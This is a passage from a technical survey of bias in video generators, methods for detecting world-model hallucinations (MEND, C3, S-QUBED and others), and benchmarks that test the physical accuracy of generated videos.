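where $x$ is a video, $c$ the prompt and $w=1$ means no extra guidance. Suppose the model shows women in 80% of videos for "nurse" and in 50% without a prompt. The odds for "nurse" are 4 to 1, and guidance of strength 3 raises them to 64 to 1, or about 98% women. If women also appeared in 80% of videos without a prompt, the share would stay at 80%. Guidance thus exaggerates what the model associates with the prompt in particular, and this often makes the prompt's typical case even more common.

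*FAIRT2V* (2026) argues that this happens with gender, because guidance applies the same text embedding at every denoising step. It measured how far the embeddings of neutral prompts for 16 occupations leaned towards one gender, and found that this correlated with gender skew in the videos. The study identifies the text pathway as the main source of demographic bias, but a correlation can't establish that, because biased training data could affect both the embedding and the video model. A more direct test of guidance would vary its strength while keeping the model, prompts and seeds the same.

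The audits of Sora, Kling, Luma and other closed products measure the combined effect of all these stages. Cai and colleagues had access to the model's weights, so they could separate the effect of tuning from the rest. They could also compare the output with video data because WebVid-10M is public. Their experiments don't isolate the effects of filtering, captioning or guidance.

### Errors in the labels

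Because auditors usually rely on automatic classifiers, labelling errors can also change the measured skew. Suppose 10 of 100 generated people are women, and a classifier mislabels one in ten women and one in ten men. It labels 9 women correctly and 9 men as women, so the measured share of women is 18%. Such errors make a strong skew look weaker. If a classifier instead tends to label unclear faces as White, it will exaggerate the share of White people.

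Cai and colleagues labelled gender and ethnicity by majority vote among three vision-language models, then checked the results against human labels on 400 videos. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.91 for gender and 0.78 for ethnicity, where 1 is perfect. When they kept only the videos on which people and models agreed, the gender score barely changed, from 0.846 to 0.863. These checks support the gender results more than the ethnicity results. But the people doing the check judged whether a video matched an attribute named in the prompt, which may be easier than labelling a person from scratch. The models also had to choose between "man" and "woman", so they measured apparent gender and could not record anyone as non-binary.

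### The objection that no reference is neutral

Cai and colleagues use equal shares as a diagnostic reference, not as a claim about the real world or a goal for every generator. This is their reply to the objection that there is no correct share of men among people baking or driving. Equal shares work well for comparing models. If one model shows 90% men and another 61%, the difference is 29 points whatever reference the auditor subtracts from both.

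The reference has to stay the same, but it changes in Cai and colleagues' ethnicity results. They define a group's score as its share minus one seventh, because they count seven groups. In each row of results, though, the scores of the groups that appeared add up to zero, which means that the reference was one divided by the number of those groups. After tuning with HPSv2.0, White people's share, calculated from the scores, fell only from 89% to 87%. Their score fell much more, from 0.64 to 0.37, because only two groups still appeared, which raised the reference from a quarter to a half.

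Equal shares also depend on how the auditor divides people up. Cai and colleagues count Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian people as three groups, so an even split would make 43% of people Asian. With a single Asian category, an even split would make 20% of people Asian.

*Mem2Fair* lets whoever runs the system set any target shares. Cai and colleagues write that deciding what counts as fair representation requires consulting the affected communities. Some prompts are less open to dispute. A video of the Founding Fathers should match the historical record, and *VMDT*'s hiring prompt names one man and one woman without giving any reason to prefer either.

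## Detecting hallucination from inside the model

A robot that plans with a world model has to act before it can compare the model's prediction with what happens. Until then, the only evidence of whether the prediction is right comes from the model's latents, its denoising steps, and how much its output changes when it predicts the same moment again. Several research groups turn this evidence into an alarm score, and the user decides how high the score must be before the robot ignores the prediction.

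Most of these scores are meant to measure uncertainty, which has two sources. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from real randomness, such as which way a pig in Minecraft will turn. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, so more data can reduce it. Only epistemic uncertainty is a warning sign of hallucination, because a model that gives the right probability to each way the pig could turn isn't hallucinating.

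### Three signals from one world model

Hansen and Wang compute three signals from their world model without labels or further training. The *tokenizer round-trip residual* is

$$u_r = \lVert \hat{z} - \text{Encode}(\text{Decode}(\hat{z})) \rVert$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the predicted next latent. The decoder draws the latent as a picture, the encoder compresses that picture again, and the residual is the distance between the two latents. If the latent stands for a familiar kind of picture, it should come back almost unchanged. A garbled layout or an invented object should not. In principle, a clean perceptual hallucination could still pass. If the encoder has already replaced an unfamiliar maze with a familiar one, the familiar maze will survive the round trip.

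*Flow instability* measures how much the estimate of the clean latent still moves late in denoising:

$$u_f = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{k \in S} \lVert \hat{x}_1^{(k)} - \hat{x}_1^{(k-1)} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{x}_1^{(k)}$ is the estimate at step $k$, and $S$ is the second half of the steps. The estimate settles early when the history and the action give the network enough information, and keeps shifting otherwise.

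*Inter-seed variance* measures how far apart the predictions are when only the starting noise changes. For $N$ seeds with predictions $\hat{z}^{(i)}$ and average $\bar{z}$, it is

$$u_s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{z}^{(i)} - \bar{z} \rVert^2$$

Hansen and Wang describe this signal as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but it includes aleatoric uncertainty too. It would be high even for a perfect model of Parisot and colleagues' simplified Pac-Man, because the ghosts in that version move at random. It also requires the most computation of the signals, since it needs $N$ predictions instead of one. Flow instability uses numbers that denoising already produces.

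### Dividing by motion

All three signals rise when a lot is moving, even if the prediction is good. Hansen and Wang therefore divide each one by $m$, the typical change in the latent from one step to the next:

$$u^{\text{norm}} = \frac{u}{m}$$

Suppose a signal has the value 0.2. Its normalized value is 2 in a slow scene where the latent usually changes by 0.1 per step, but only 0.2 in a fast scene where the latent usually changes by 1.

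They tested the normalized signals on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the 200 training tasks. Each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the rollout's PSNR gain over repeating the last frame, so rollouts with higher signals tended to be worse. They also measured how well the signals identify the tasks on which the model ignores actions or produces divergent rollouts.

| Signal | AUROC, ignored actions | AUROC, divergent rollouts |
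|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual, normalized | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability, normalized | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance, normalized | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Flow instability, not normalized | 0.752 | 0.854 |
| Motion $m$ alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |

Normalizing clearly helped flow instability, but motion alone identified divergent rollouts about as well as any of the three signals. The label may partly explain this. Repeating the last frame is hard to beat when a scene hardly moves, so the rollout is more likely to be labelled divergent. Dividing by a small $m$ also raises the signal in those scenes. The correlation of −0.80 uses the same PSNR gain, so the same effect may have strengthened it. The signals add more for detecting ignored actions, where all three beat motion by at least 0.065.

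Hansen and Wang take the agreement between three different signals as evidence that they detect something real, but dividing all three by the same $m$ makes them more alike, which weakens this evidence. The AUROC values also compare whole tasks, so they show that the signals can identify a troublesome game, but not that they can identify the moment in Pong when the ball is about to teleport.

### MEND and the distance from reachable states

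Alrasheed and colleagues define hallucination as a prediction outside the reachable set, and they train a separate network to estimate how far a prediction lies outside that set. Their method, MEND, works on a frozen copy of the world model DINO-WM, whose latent has 196 *tokens*, each describing one patch of the image.

Training uses only real transitions. The procedure takes a state $z_t$ and the state $z_{t+1}$ that really followed, and adds random noise $\varepsilon$ of scale $\sigma$:

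$$\tilde{z} = z_{t+1} + \sigma\varepsilon$$

The network $s_\theta$ receives $\tilde{z}$, $z_t$ and $\sigma$, and learns to output $-\varepsilon/\sigma$, which points back towards the real state. After enough examples it approximates the score, the gradient of the log density, for states that can follow $z_t$. At a distance $r$ from the nearest reachable state, the score has a length of about $r/\sigma^2$ when $\sigma$ is small. MEND therefore uses its squared length as the alarm score:

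$$D = \lVert s_\theta(\hat{z}_{t+1} \mid z_t, \sigma) \rVert^2$$

The same output has a separate part for each token, and the longest parts show which patches look wrong. The network has 10.3 million parameters and takes about half as much computation to run as one world-model prediction.

Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks, Wall and PointMaze, and compared it with a single bell-shaped distribution fitted to valid states. They measured localization with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes what fraction of the flagged tokens are wrong as the threshold loosens. Guessing would score 0.50.

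| Measure | Wall | PointMaze |
|---|---|---|
| Detection by MEND (AUROC) | 0.801 | 0.691 |
| Detection by a single Gaussian (AUROC) | 0.648 | 0.631 |
| Localization by MEND (AUPRC) | 0.712 | 0.874 |

Localization is useful because the errors are concentrated. The most suspicious fifth of the tokens contained about a third of the total error in single-step predictions and over 80% in long rollouts. On PointMaze, localization hardly got worse with depth, even though the total error more than doubled.

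The test labels only separate above-median errors from below-median ones, so an AUROC of 0.80 means MEND can often tell a worse prediction from a better one. It doesn't show how well MEND would find rare, clearly false predictions.

MEND also does not use the action. When Alrasheed and colleagues added it to the network, the AUROC on Wall stayed at 0.799. A detector that infers the action from the predicted transition and compares it with the real one scored 0.490, no better than guessing. They explain that the world model received the action as input, so even its wrong predictions tend to be consistent with that action. They expect action checks to help more in environments with random events. MEND cannot detect the error when a Minecraft trunk cracks after the player has let go of the button, because a cracking trunk is a reachable state.

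MEND also uses the score to correct the prediction, moving it a short way along the score to $\hat{z}_{t+1} + \sigma^2 s_\theta$. This lowered the error by 6.4% on Wall and 3.0% on PointMaze. A correction made only at the first step of a rollout soon lost its effect, so MEND has to repeat it at every step. In a rollout test on Wall, repeated correction reduced the error by 8.2% at the first step but only 3.5% at the ninth. The uncorrected error grew by 60% between those two steps.

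The gains are small because the score only points towards the reachable set. If the predicted agent is slightly to the left of its correct position, in a spot it could also have reached, the correction doesn't move it back. Alrasheed and colleagues present the correction as a feasibility result and haven't tested whether it helps a controller.

### What an AUROC of 0.80 means in use

AUROC doesn't depend on how common false predictions are, but the usefulness of an alarm does. Suppose 5% of a model's predictions are false. With an AUROC of 0.80, a typical threshold might catch 70% of the false predictions and raise a false alarm on 25% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 predictions, 50 are false and 35 of those trigger the alarm. Of the 950 good predictions, about 238 trigger it too. The share of alarms that are correct is

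$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.70}{0.05 \times 0.70 + 0.95 \times 0.25} \approx 0.13$$

or about 13 in every 100. If half the predictions were false, as in the labels for MEND, the same threshold would give about 74 correct alarms per 100.

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms correct but misses more false predictions. If the scores of good and false predictions follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with its false-alarm rate lowered to 5% would catch only about a third of the false predictions, and about 25 of every 100 alarms would be correct.

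The original threshold can still be worthwhile when discarding a prediction does little harm. About 2% of the predictions that raise no alarm are false, compared with 5% of all predictions, but the system has to discard 27% of its predictions. False alarms also add up over a rollout. If they were independent, 94% of correct ten-step rollouts would set off at least one.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) evaluates UNISafe on a robot arm working near a vase. UNISafe is a safety filter that treats a state as unsafe when several trained models disagree about it. It had the lowest failure rate after conditions changed, but it intervened so often that the robot stalled and frequently didn't finish the task.

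### C3 and calibrated confidence

An alarm score only ranks predictions. With a probability, an engineer would also know how often to expect an error. Probabilities are *calibrated* if they match real frequencies, so that about 80% of predictions given 80% confidence turn out right.

Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, train a robot video model to produce such probabilities. Their method, C3, adds a small network that uses the video model's internal features. For every number in the generated latent, it predicts the probability $\hat{q}$ that the number lies within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of the true value. During training, the recorded video shows whether it did ($y = 1$) or didn't ($y = 0$), and one version of C3 minimizes the *Brier score*:

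$$(\hat{q} - y)^2$$

This penalty is lowest on average when the predicted probability matches how often the prediction is right. If a number is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 for a prediction of 70%, 0.25 for 50% and 0.30 for 100%. C3 then converts the probabilities into a heatmap over the video. In one clip, the model hallucinates a green object in the robot's gripper, and the heatmap marks that area as uncertain.

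To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues sort the predictions into 20 bins by confidence and compute the *expected calibration error*:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. They evaluated C3 on held-out recordings from two collections of real robot data, 110 from Bridge and 83 from DROID. On DROID the ECE was 0.073, so confidence was off by about 7 percentage points on average, and by 17 in the worst bin.

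Good calibration doesn't make C3 a good detector. If 95% of a video's patches are right, a constant confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the green object from the table. On Bridge, the correlation between confidence and error was −0.37 for a version with a fixed $\varepsilon$ and −0.17 for one with an adjustable $\varepsilon$. On DROID, the adjustable version reached −0.15. These correlations are weak, but very unlikely to be due to chance.

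Mei and colleagues also compared C3 with the variance across several videos generated from the same input, which is close to Hansen and Wang's inter-seed variance. The variance correlated with the error at 0.42 and C3's confidence at −0.36, so the simpler method did slightly better. C3 takes less computation because it needs only one generated video, but it requires access to the model's internals and recordings of true outcomes for training.

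Chen and colleagues likewise train a separate network on recorded outcomes. For each chunk of eight frames, it predicts their hallucination score from the generated frames, the current observation, the first image of the rollout and the actions, which MEND does not use.

The opposite combination, good ranking with poor calibration, also occurs. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) examined an *ensemble*, a group of five models trained for the same task, which was to predict the body state of a four-legged robot rather than video. The spread between the models' predictions ranked errors very well at 100 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But only 4.6% of errors were smaller than one standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected if the spread had been the right size.

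One cause is that the system feeds the members' average prediction back to all of them at every step, so their differences can't build up the way the real error does. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33%. A planner could use this ensemble to decide which of two rollouts to trust more, but not to tell whether the expected error is one centimetre or ten. That distinction matters for any detector, although the study covers only one robot, one gait and one dataset.

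### S-QUBED and closed video generators

C3 can't run on a commercial generator that returns only finished clips. S-QUBED, by Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, only needs to submit prompts and receive videos. It is meant to separate vagueness in the prompt from gaps in what the model has learned.

Given a prompt $\ell$, such as "a cat doing something", a language model first writes ten more specific versions $Z$. The generator then makes ten videos $V$ for each. S-QUBED converts the prompts and the videos into embeddings and fits a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere to each set. It then calculates the *entropy* $h$, a measure of how spread out each distribution is. The total uncertainty is

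$$h(V \mid \ell) = h(V \mid Z) + h(Z \mid \ell)$$

The last term is aleatoric because a vague prompt allows many different versions. The term $h(V \mid Z)$ is epistemic, on the reasoning that videos generated from the same detailed prompt should look alike if the model has learned the subject.

The equation isn't exact, because the right-hand side is the joint entropy of the detailed prompt and the video, not the entropy of the video alone. If two detailed prompts always led to the same video, the sum would still count the choice between them as uncertainty. The epistemic label is also debatable, since even a detailed prompt leaves room for legitimate variety in lighting, camera angle and movement.

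Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar tested S-QUBED on Cosmos-Predict2, an open generator, with prompts from two video collections, Panda-70M and VidGen-1M. They measured accuracy as the similarity between each generated video and the real one according to CLIP, a model that compares images by meaning. On Panda-70M, higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy, a result significant at the 99% level. On VidGen-1M, the result reached only 89.9%, below the usual 95% standard. For the separate epistemic estimate, the levels were 98.3% on Panda-70M and 91.7% on VidGen-1M.

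They describe these results as calibration, but they test only the ranking, not whether the stated probabilities are right. Their choice of CLIP also favours the method somewhat. They selected it because it was the only one of four accuracy measures that fell significantly as vagueness rose across ten ranked Panda-70M prompts.

S-QUBED needs 100 videos per prompt. At the time of the study, Google's Veo 3 allowed between 5 and 20 videos a month, so a single estimate would have taken at least five months. The method suits closed generators in principle, but its published results come from an open one.

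### Confident where there are no data

The main objection to all these methods is that a model can be stable and confident about situations absent from its training data. It can give high probability to a hallucinated success, such as a carrot that rises although the gripper missed it, and such a video could pass every check. If the carrot rises with every seed, the inter-seed variance is low. The denoising estimate may settle quickly, and a raised carrot is a familiar image that survives the round trip. MEND and C3's added network may also miss the error if they learned only from successful grasps.

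*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that, in language models, a signal based only on a model's own distribution can't expose an error the model makes with certainty, and it proposes using a second model as a check. For video, a second model would help only if its training data didn't have the same gap as the first's.

An ensemble is a partial answer because separately trained networks may extrapolate differently, which running one network with different seeds can't show. But *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that even ensemble disagreement isn't a reliable estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In its idealized analysis, each network keeps its random initial values in directions the data don't determine, so the variance between networks depends on the scale of those values. Halving the scale cuts the variance to a quarter,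 even though the data and the gaps in them are the same. Practical ensembles only partly match this case.

In experiments, Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that ensemble disagreement ranked a world model's errors well near the training data but less well further away, where a warning matters most. Adding a measure of distance from the training data made the ranking worse on new families of test cases, where ensemble disagreement by itself remained informative.

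In another test, Vakalis compared the predicted and real effects of actions on Cheetah, a simulated running task. The overall predicted change in the features pointed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect alignment. But the part of this change that determines the runner's speed was almost unrelated to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A detector that scores a prediction's general plausibility could miss this error. The error was this severe in only some of the models and tasks tested.

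The available tests outside the training conditions are uneven:

| Method | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 10 unseen tasks | Average of 3.86, against 1.33 on 10 familiar tasks |
| MEND | None beyond Wall and PointMaze | – |
| C3 | 50 robot recordings in altered scenes | Heatmaps marked unfamiliar regions, with a very small loss of calibration |
| S-QUBED | None separate from the main tests | – |
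| Ensemble disagreement | Cases far from the training data | Ranking of errors deteriorated |

The residual nearly tripled on unseen tasks, so the objection doesn't apply to every unfamiliar case. This explains why Hansen and Wang could use the residual to choose new training data. But the residual responds mainly to unfamiliar pictures. After they retrained the whole model on recordings of an idle agent, the residual fell from 3.77 to 1.49, even though the planner's control score fell too. When they retrained only the dynamics model on random actions, rollouts improved slightly, but the residual rose to 4.17.

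The C3 test has a similar limit. Mei and colleagues changed the background, the lighting, the clutter, the target object or the look of the gripper, with ten recordings for each. They attached towels and soft toys to the gripper, choosing light ones that wouldn't noticeably alter how the robot moved. They report an ECE of about 0.10 alongside these tests, but don't make clear whether it refers to the altered scenes or ordinary ones. The method's theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution.

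Both positive results therefore concern scenes that look unfamiliar. The carrot that rises after a missed grasp looks familiar, and the prediction is wrong only because of where the gripper closed. For errors like this, it is safer to compare the planned state and action directly with the recorded data, because that comparison doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

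## Judging the finished video

A tester can compare a finished video with evidence the model was never given, such as a recording of the real event or a law of physics. This can expose errors even when the model's confidence is high, but too late for a robot that has to act on the prediction. The tests below give a generator a text prompt, usually with a starting picture, but no motor commands, so they concern open video generators even when the scene contains a robot.

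### Against footage of the real event

Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, built the Physics-IQ benchmark from 396 recordings. They staged 66 events, such as a row of falling dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, and filmed each one twice from three angles. Each generator has to continue a recording for five seconds. Those that accept video receive up to three seconds of the preceding footage, and the others receive only its last frame.

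Three of the four measures concern movement. A program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame in the real and generated clips, then calculates how much the marked regions overlap:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M_{\text{real}} \cap M_{\text{gen}}|}{|M_{\text{real}} \cup M_{\text{gen}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the set of marked pixels, and the score ranges from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). The first measure pools the whole clip, so it tests only where things move. The second compares the clips frame by frame, so it also tests when they move. If a generated ball rolls along the right path but starts so late that it never overlaps the real ball, it scores 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second. The third measure accounts for how much movement occurs in each place, and the fourth is the squared pixel error.

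Motamed and colleagues combine the measures and rescale the result so that two real takes of the same event score 100. In January 2025 the best model they tested scored 29.5. Their models, including the original Sora and Runway Gen 3, are now old, but Wan 2.2, a newer open generator, still scored below 29.5 with standard sampling in Zheng and colleagues' tests of October 2026.

The second take shows how much small chance differences affect the result, but two takes can't cover every way an event could go. If a tipped bottle could roll left or right and rolled left in both takes, a realistic video of it rolling right would score close to zero for movement.

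### By a checklist of laws

A checklist doesn't need a recording of the outcome. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *WorldModelBench*, collected 350 prompts from areas such as driving, robotics and animation, and 65 people scored the resulting videos out of 10. A video gets up to three points for following the instruction and two for image quality and smoothness. The other five are for physics, with one point for each of these conditions:

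- Objects don't start moving without a force.
- Solid objects don't deform or change size for no reason.
- Liquids flow naturally.
- Objects don't pass through each other.
- Nothing floats that should fall.

Among 14 models, all now more than a year and a half old, Kling scored highest with 8.82 and the image-to-video version of OpenSora lowest with 5.83. About two thirds of that gap came from the scores for following instructions and for image quality. On gravity, OpenSora scored slightly higher than Kling, 0.94 to 0.93. Every model scored at least 0.92 on liquids, probably because a clip with no liquid in it can't break the rule. The total is therefore a weak measure of physics, and the separate scores are more useful. Among the physics rules, the models differed most clearly on deformation, where scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.88.

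### By a relation between two objects

A checklist catches only errors that a viewer can see. A block can slide down a ramp at many different speeds without looking wrong, because the viewer doesn't know how rough the ramp is. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, get around this by putting two objects in each scene and testing whether their movements fit together. For example, two blocks with different masses but the same surface material should reach the bottom of identical ramps together. Their acceleration is

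$$a = g(\sin\theta - \mu\cos\theta)$$

where $g$ is gravity, $\theta$ the angle of the ramp and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. Mass doesn't appear in the equation. The tester can check the arrival times without knowing the frame rate or the size of the blocks.

The benchmark has 529 scenes and covers eight kinds of physical behaviour, including falling, bouncing, rolling and swinging. For most of them, a program tracks both objects and calculates a quantity $F$ that should be the same for each. The score is

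$$S = 1 - \frac{|F_1 - F_2|}{|F_1| + |F_2|}$$

A clip might show both blocks sliding smoothly, but with one arriving after 1.0 seconds and the other after 1.5. It could score 10 out of 10 on the WorldModelBench checklist, because the blocks follow the instruction, keep their shape and stay on the ramp. On Principia, $F$ is the arrival time, so the clip scores $1 - 0.5/2.5 = 0.80$, while real recordings of this experiment average 0.96. Neither block looks wrong by itself, but the difference in their arrival times violates the law that the scene was designed to test.

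Conversely, a clip can get full marks for timing and lose a point on the checklist if the blocks arrive together but one changes shape on the way. Two balls that both fall under half of Earth's gravity would also pass the timing test, because the ratio of their fall times is still correct. This gap matters in practice because Khanbayov and Kurban found that the random seed can determine how strong gravity is in a clip.

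The 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.2 had the highest average score, 0.419. Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.409 and Veo 3.1 scored 0.379, while the weakest of the six generators scored 0.148. Any clip in which the objects don't move in roughly the expected direction gets 0, so these averages combine two kinds of failure. If no clips got 0, a score of 0.42 would mean that one quantity was almost four times the other. Veo 3.1's scores for the sliding blocks averaged 0.39 with a standard deviation of 0.40, which fits a mix of clips that got 0 and clips that were fairly accurate.

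The formula is also lenient when the expected difference is small. A thin-walled hollow cylinder should take about 15% longer to roll down a ramp than a solid one. A clip in which both arrive together shows none of this difference but still scores about 0.93.

### By questions about what happened

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, test whether a video reaches the right outcome and whether it gets there in the right way. Each of their 436 cases has a starting picture and a prompt, such as what happens when a person quickly pulls a tablecloth away. It also has five to seven questions with known answers. A VLM answers them from the generated video, and a language model marks the answers. Some questions are about what is visible, and others are about the order of events or their cause. The main score is

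$$\text{Score} = A^{0.8} D^{0.2}$$

where $A$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $D$ is the average accuracy on order and cause. The second term lowers the score of a video that gets the scene right but the process wrong, though the penalty is mild. For Wan 2.2, $D$ was only 57% of $A$, and this lowered its score from 19.6 to 17.5.

Seedance 2.0 scored highest, with 39.8 out of 100. The other four commercial generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, scored between 32 and 36, and the six open ones scored between 14 and 18. The scores also depend on several other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions and answers, and people checked only a sample of them. The VLM may also misread a correct video.

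A generator can also fail because it didn't infer what change the prompt called for. When Wu and colleagues added a description of the expected change to the prompt, accuracy rose from 35% to 45% for Sora 2 and by 10 to 15 percentage points for the open models they tested this way. So in some cases the generator could produce the right change once the prompt described it.

The starting picture is another possible source of error. *Apple-π* (2026) uses 400 scenes from mechanics, with quantities such as mass and initial velocity written or drawn on the first frame. It first tests whether a generator can reproduce the numbers and isolate the objects, then whether it can choose the right formula and predict a later state, and finally whether it can generate the full motion. In one failure, the generator kept the object and its velocity arrow in the picture but misread the arrow's direction, so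 the object ended up in the wrong place. A test that checked only the final position would count this as bad physics, even if the motion was correct for the direction the generator used.

Seedance 2.0 had the highest average score of the video generators on this test, at 0.473 out of 1. It scored 0.597 for copying the numbers and 0.315 for generating the full motion. The steps don't fully separate the causes of failure, because the generator has to give its answers as pictures. A version of Wan 2.2 trained on reasoning videos scored 0.923 for copying the numbers and 0.001 for choosing and writing the formula. It may not have learned the law, or it may be unable to draw a formula that isn't already in the picture.

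### By counting errors of each type

For robot video, Khose, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WFM-Eval*, count specific errors. An object detector called Molmo finds the objects in each generated frame, and a program compares their positions with a real recording of the same task. An object that appears from nowhere has a weight of 10, one that vanishes 8, one that jumps 5 and one that drifts away from its recorded position 3. The severity score is

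$$H = \min\left(1, \frac{\sum_e w(e)}{MK}\right)$$

where $w(e)$ is the weight of error $e$, $M$ the number of frames and $K$ the number of tracked objects. Lower is better. A clip with 50 frames and four objects would score 0.175 if two objects appeared from nowhere and five position drifts occurred.

Khose and colleagues compared five generators on two sets of robot tasks: 92 in which a humanoid picks up and places objects (GR1) and 210 in which a two-armed robot works in a kitchen (AgiBot). Lower scores are better. NVIDIA's Cosmos Predict2 ranked first on GR1 (0.396) and last on AgiBot (0.699), while HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked third on GR1 (0.482) and first on AgiBot (0.596). The reversal also appears in the plain count of objects that appear or vanish, so it doesn't depend on the chosen weights. A developer who tested on only one of these sets could pick the wrong generator for the other.

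Separate counts also show what changed between versions. On GR1, Predict2.5 invented or lost about twice as many objects per frame as Predict2, but it made fewer position errors. The comparison relies on a single recording, so if the generated robot moves a cup along a different but equally good path, the program may count this as drift. Any systematic mistake by Molmo also affects all the counts.

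Text-to-video clips usually have no matching recording to compare against. A single hallucination rate for a hallucination dataset of these clips, such as *ViBe*, would mix videos that ignore the prompt with videos that break physical law, so separate rates are more informative.

The benchmarks use different scales and cases, so their scores aren't comparable with one another:

| Benchmark | Cases | Model scores | Newest models tested |
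|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-IQ | 396 recordings | Up to 29.5 of 100 | Original Sora, Runway Gen 3 |
| WorldModelBench | 350 prompts | 5.83 to 8.82 of 10 | Kling, Runway and Luma, early 2025 |
| Principia | 529 scenes | 0.148 to 0.419 of 1 | Gemini Omni Flash, Veo 3.1 |
| WorldReasonBench | 436 cases | 14.4 to 39.8 of 100 | Seedance 2.0, Sora 2, Veo 3.1 |
| Apple-π | 400 scenes | 0.177 to 0.473 of 1 | Seedance 2.0, Veo 3.1 |
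| WFM-Eval, GR1 | 92 tasks | 0.518 to 0.396 (lower is better) | Veo 3.1, HunyuanVideo 1.5 |
| WFM-Eval, AgiBot | 210 tasks | 0.699 to 0.596 (lower is better) | Veo 3.1, HunyuanVideo 1.5 |

### Realistic videos and motionless ones

All six generators in Principia scored around 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality. Such benchmarks reward sharp frames and smooth movement, and the clip of the two blocks has both. Its only fault is the difference between the blocks' arrival times, which can't be seen in any single frame.

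Thozhiyoor and colleagues call visual quality and physical accuracy nearly unrelated. Their results show that a good visual score doesn't guarantee correct physics, but we can't tell from six models with almost the same visual score whether the two are related in general. The generators in WorldReasonBench differ more in quality, and the commercial ones lead both in reasoning and in an overall rating that includes consistency and appearance. However, reasoning makes up 40% of that rating, which accounts for some of the agreement.

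A video can also avoid physical errors by showing very little movement. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar et al., 2026) had people rate 439 robot clips from four generators. The raters scored physical plausibility from 1 to 4 and recorded separately whether the robot completed its task. For 119 of the clips, the prompt also gave a property that the picture didn't show, such as tea as thick as molasses. The raters scored how well each of these clips reflected the property, also from 1 to 4.

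On these 119 clips, the generator MAGI had the highest average plausibility, 3.10, but it completed only 6.7% of the tasks. Its robot often stayed nearly still. The raters followed their instructions to judge only the physics visible in the clip, and a robot that hardly moves has little chance to break a physical law. All 21 of MAGI's plausible clips ignored the stated property.

Generators other than MAGI also produced plausible clips that ignored the prompt. Across all four generators, 34 of the 47 plausible clips ignored it, and without MAGI the figure was 13 of 26. Some of these clips contain plenty of movement. Wan 2.2 poured the thick tea as if it were water, and the raters gave this clip full marks for plausibility. Of the 28 clips that did reflect the property, 15 were physically implausible. In one of them, a heavy tape dispenser correctly stayed where it was, but the robot's hand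 passed through it.

How much a motionless clip loses depends on the scoring rule. It would get 0 on all three of Physics-IQ's movement measures, and 0 on Principia because the expected motion is missing. On WorldModelBench, a still view of objects at rest would lose all three points for following the instruction but could keep the other seven, which is higher than the average scores of six of the 14 models that Li and colleagues tested.

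### People as judges

Several of these tests rely on people's judgements, and people often disagree. In WorldModelBench, two raters comparing a pair of videos by total score ranked the same video higher 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Their scores were usually within two points of each other, which is loose agreement given that the best and worst models' averages differ by only three points. A model's average is more reliable than the score of a single clip because averaging over many videos removes much of the random disagreement.

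Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. Someone who believes that heavier blocks slide faster would accept a false clip in which the heavier block wins and might reject a correct one in which they tie. If most raters believed this, they would agree with each other and still be wrong. Li and colleagues compared the crowd's votes with those of ten experts with at least PhD-level training in computer science, but similar votes from the two groups don't rule out shared misconceptions about physics. Principia avoids this problem by measuring the motion, but only for scenes with a known physical law and objects that a program can track.

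People may also be judging more than physics when they rate videos. For WorldReasonBench, 15 trained annotators rated videos on reasoning (40% of the total), consistency over time (30%) and appearance (30%). Wu and colleagues turned these ratings into about 6,000 preferences between pairs of videos and used them to rank the generators. Their question-based score produced almost the same ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.955.

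That figure is high partly because the commercial generators were all far better than the open ones. A score that separated the two groups but ordered the models randomly within each would still have an average correlation of 0.75 with the human ranking. The question-based score clearly beats that baseline. A VLM judge that compared the videos directly did not beat it by much. Its reported correlation was 0.804, and the ranks printed in the paper give only 0.76.

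### VLMs as judges

A VLM judge can rate thousands of videos cheaply, but many rate almost every video as plausible. *PhyDetEx* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) tested this on 250 physically plausible and 250 implausible videos. The plausible half included both real and generated videos, so that a judge couldn't succeed just by telling the two apart.

| Judge | Implausible videos detected | Plausible videos accepted | Average of the two |
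|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 10.4% | 97.6% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 57.2% | 86.4% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 58.4% | 90.0% | 74.2% |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 58.4% | 92.8% | 75.6% |
| PhyDetEx (7B, fine-tuned) | 75.6% | 89.2% | 82.4% |

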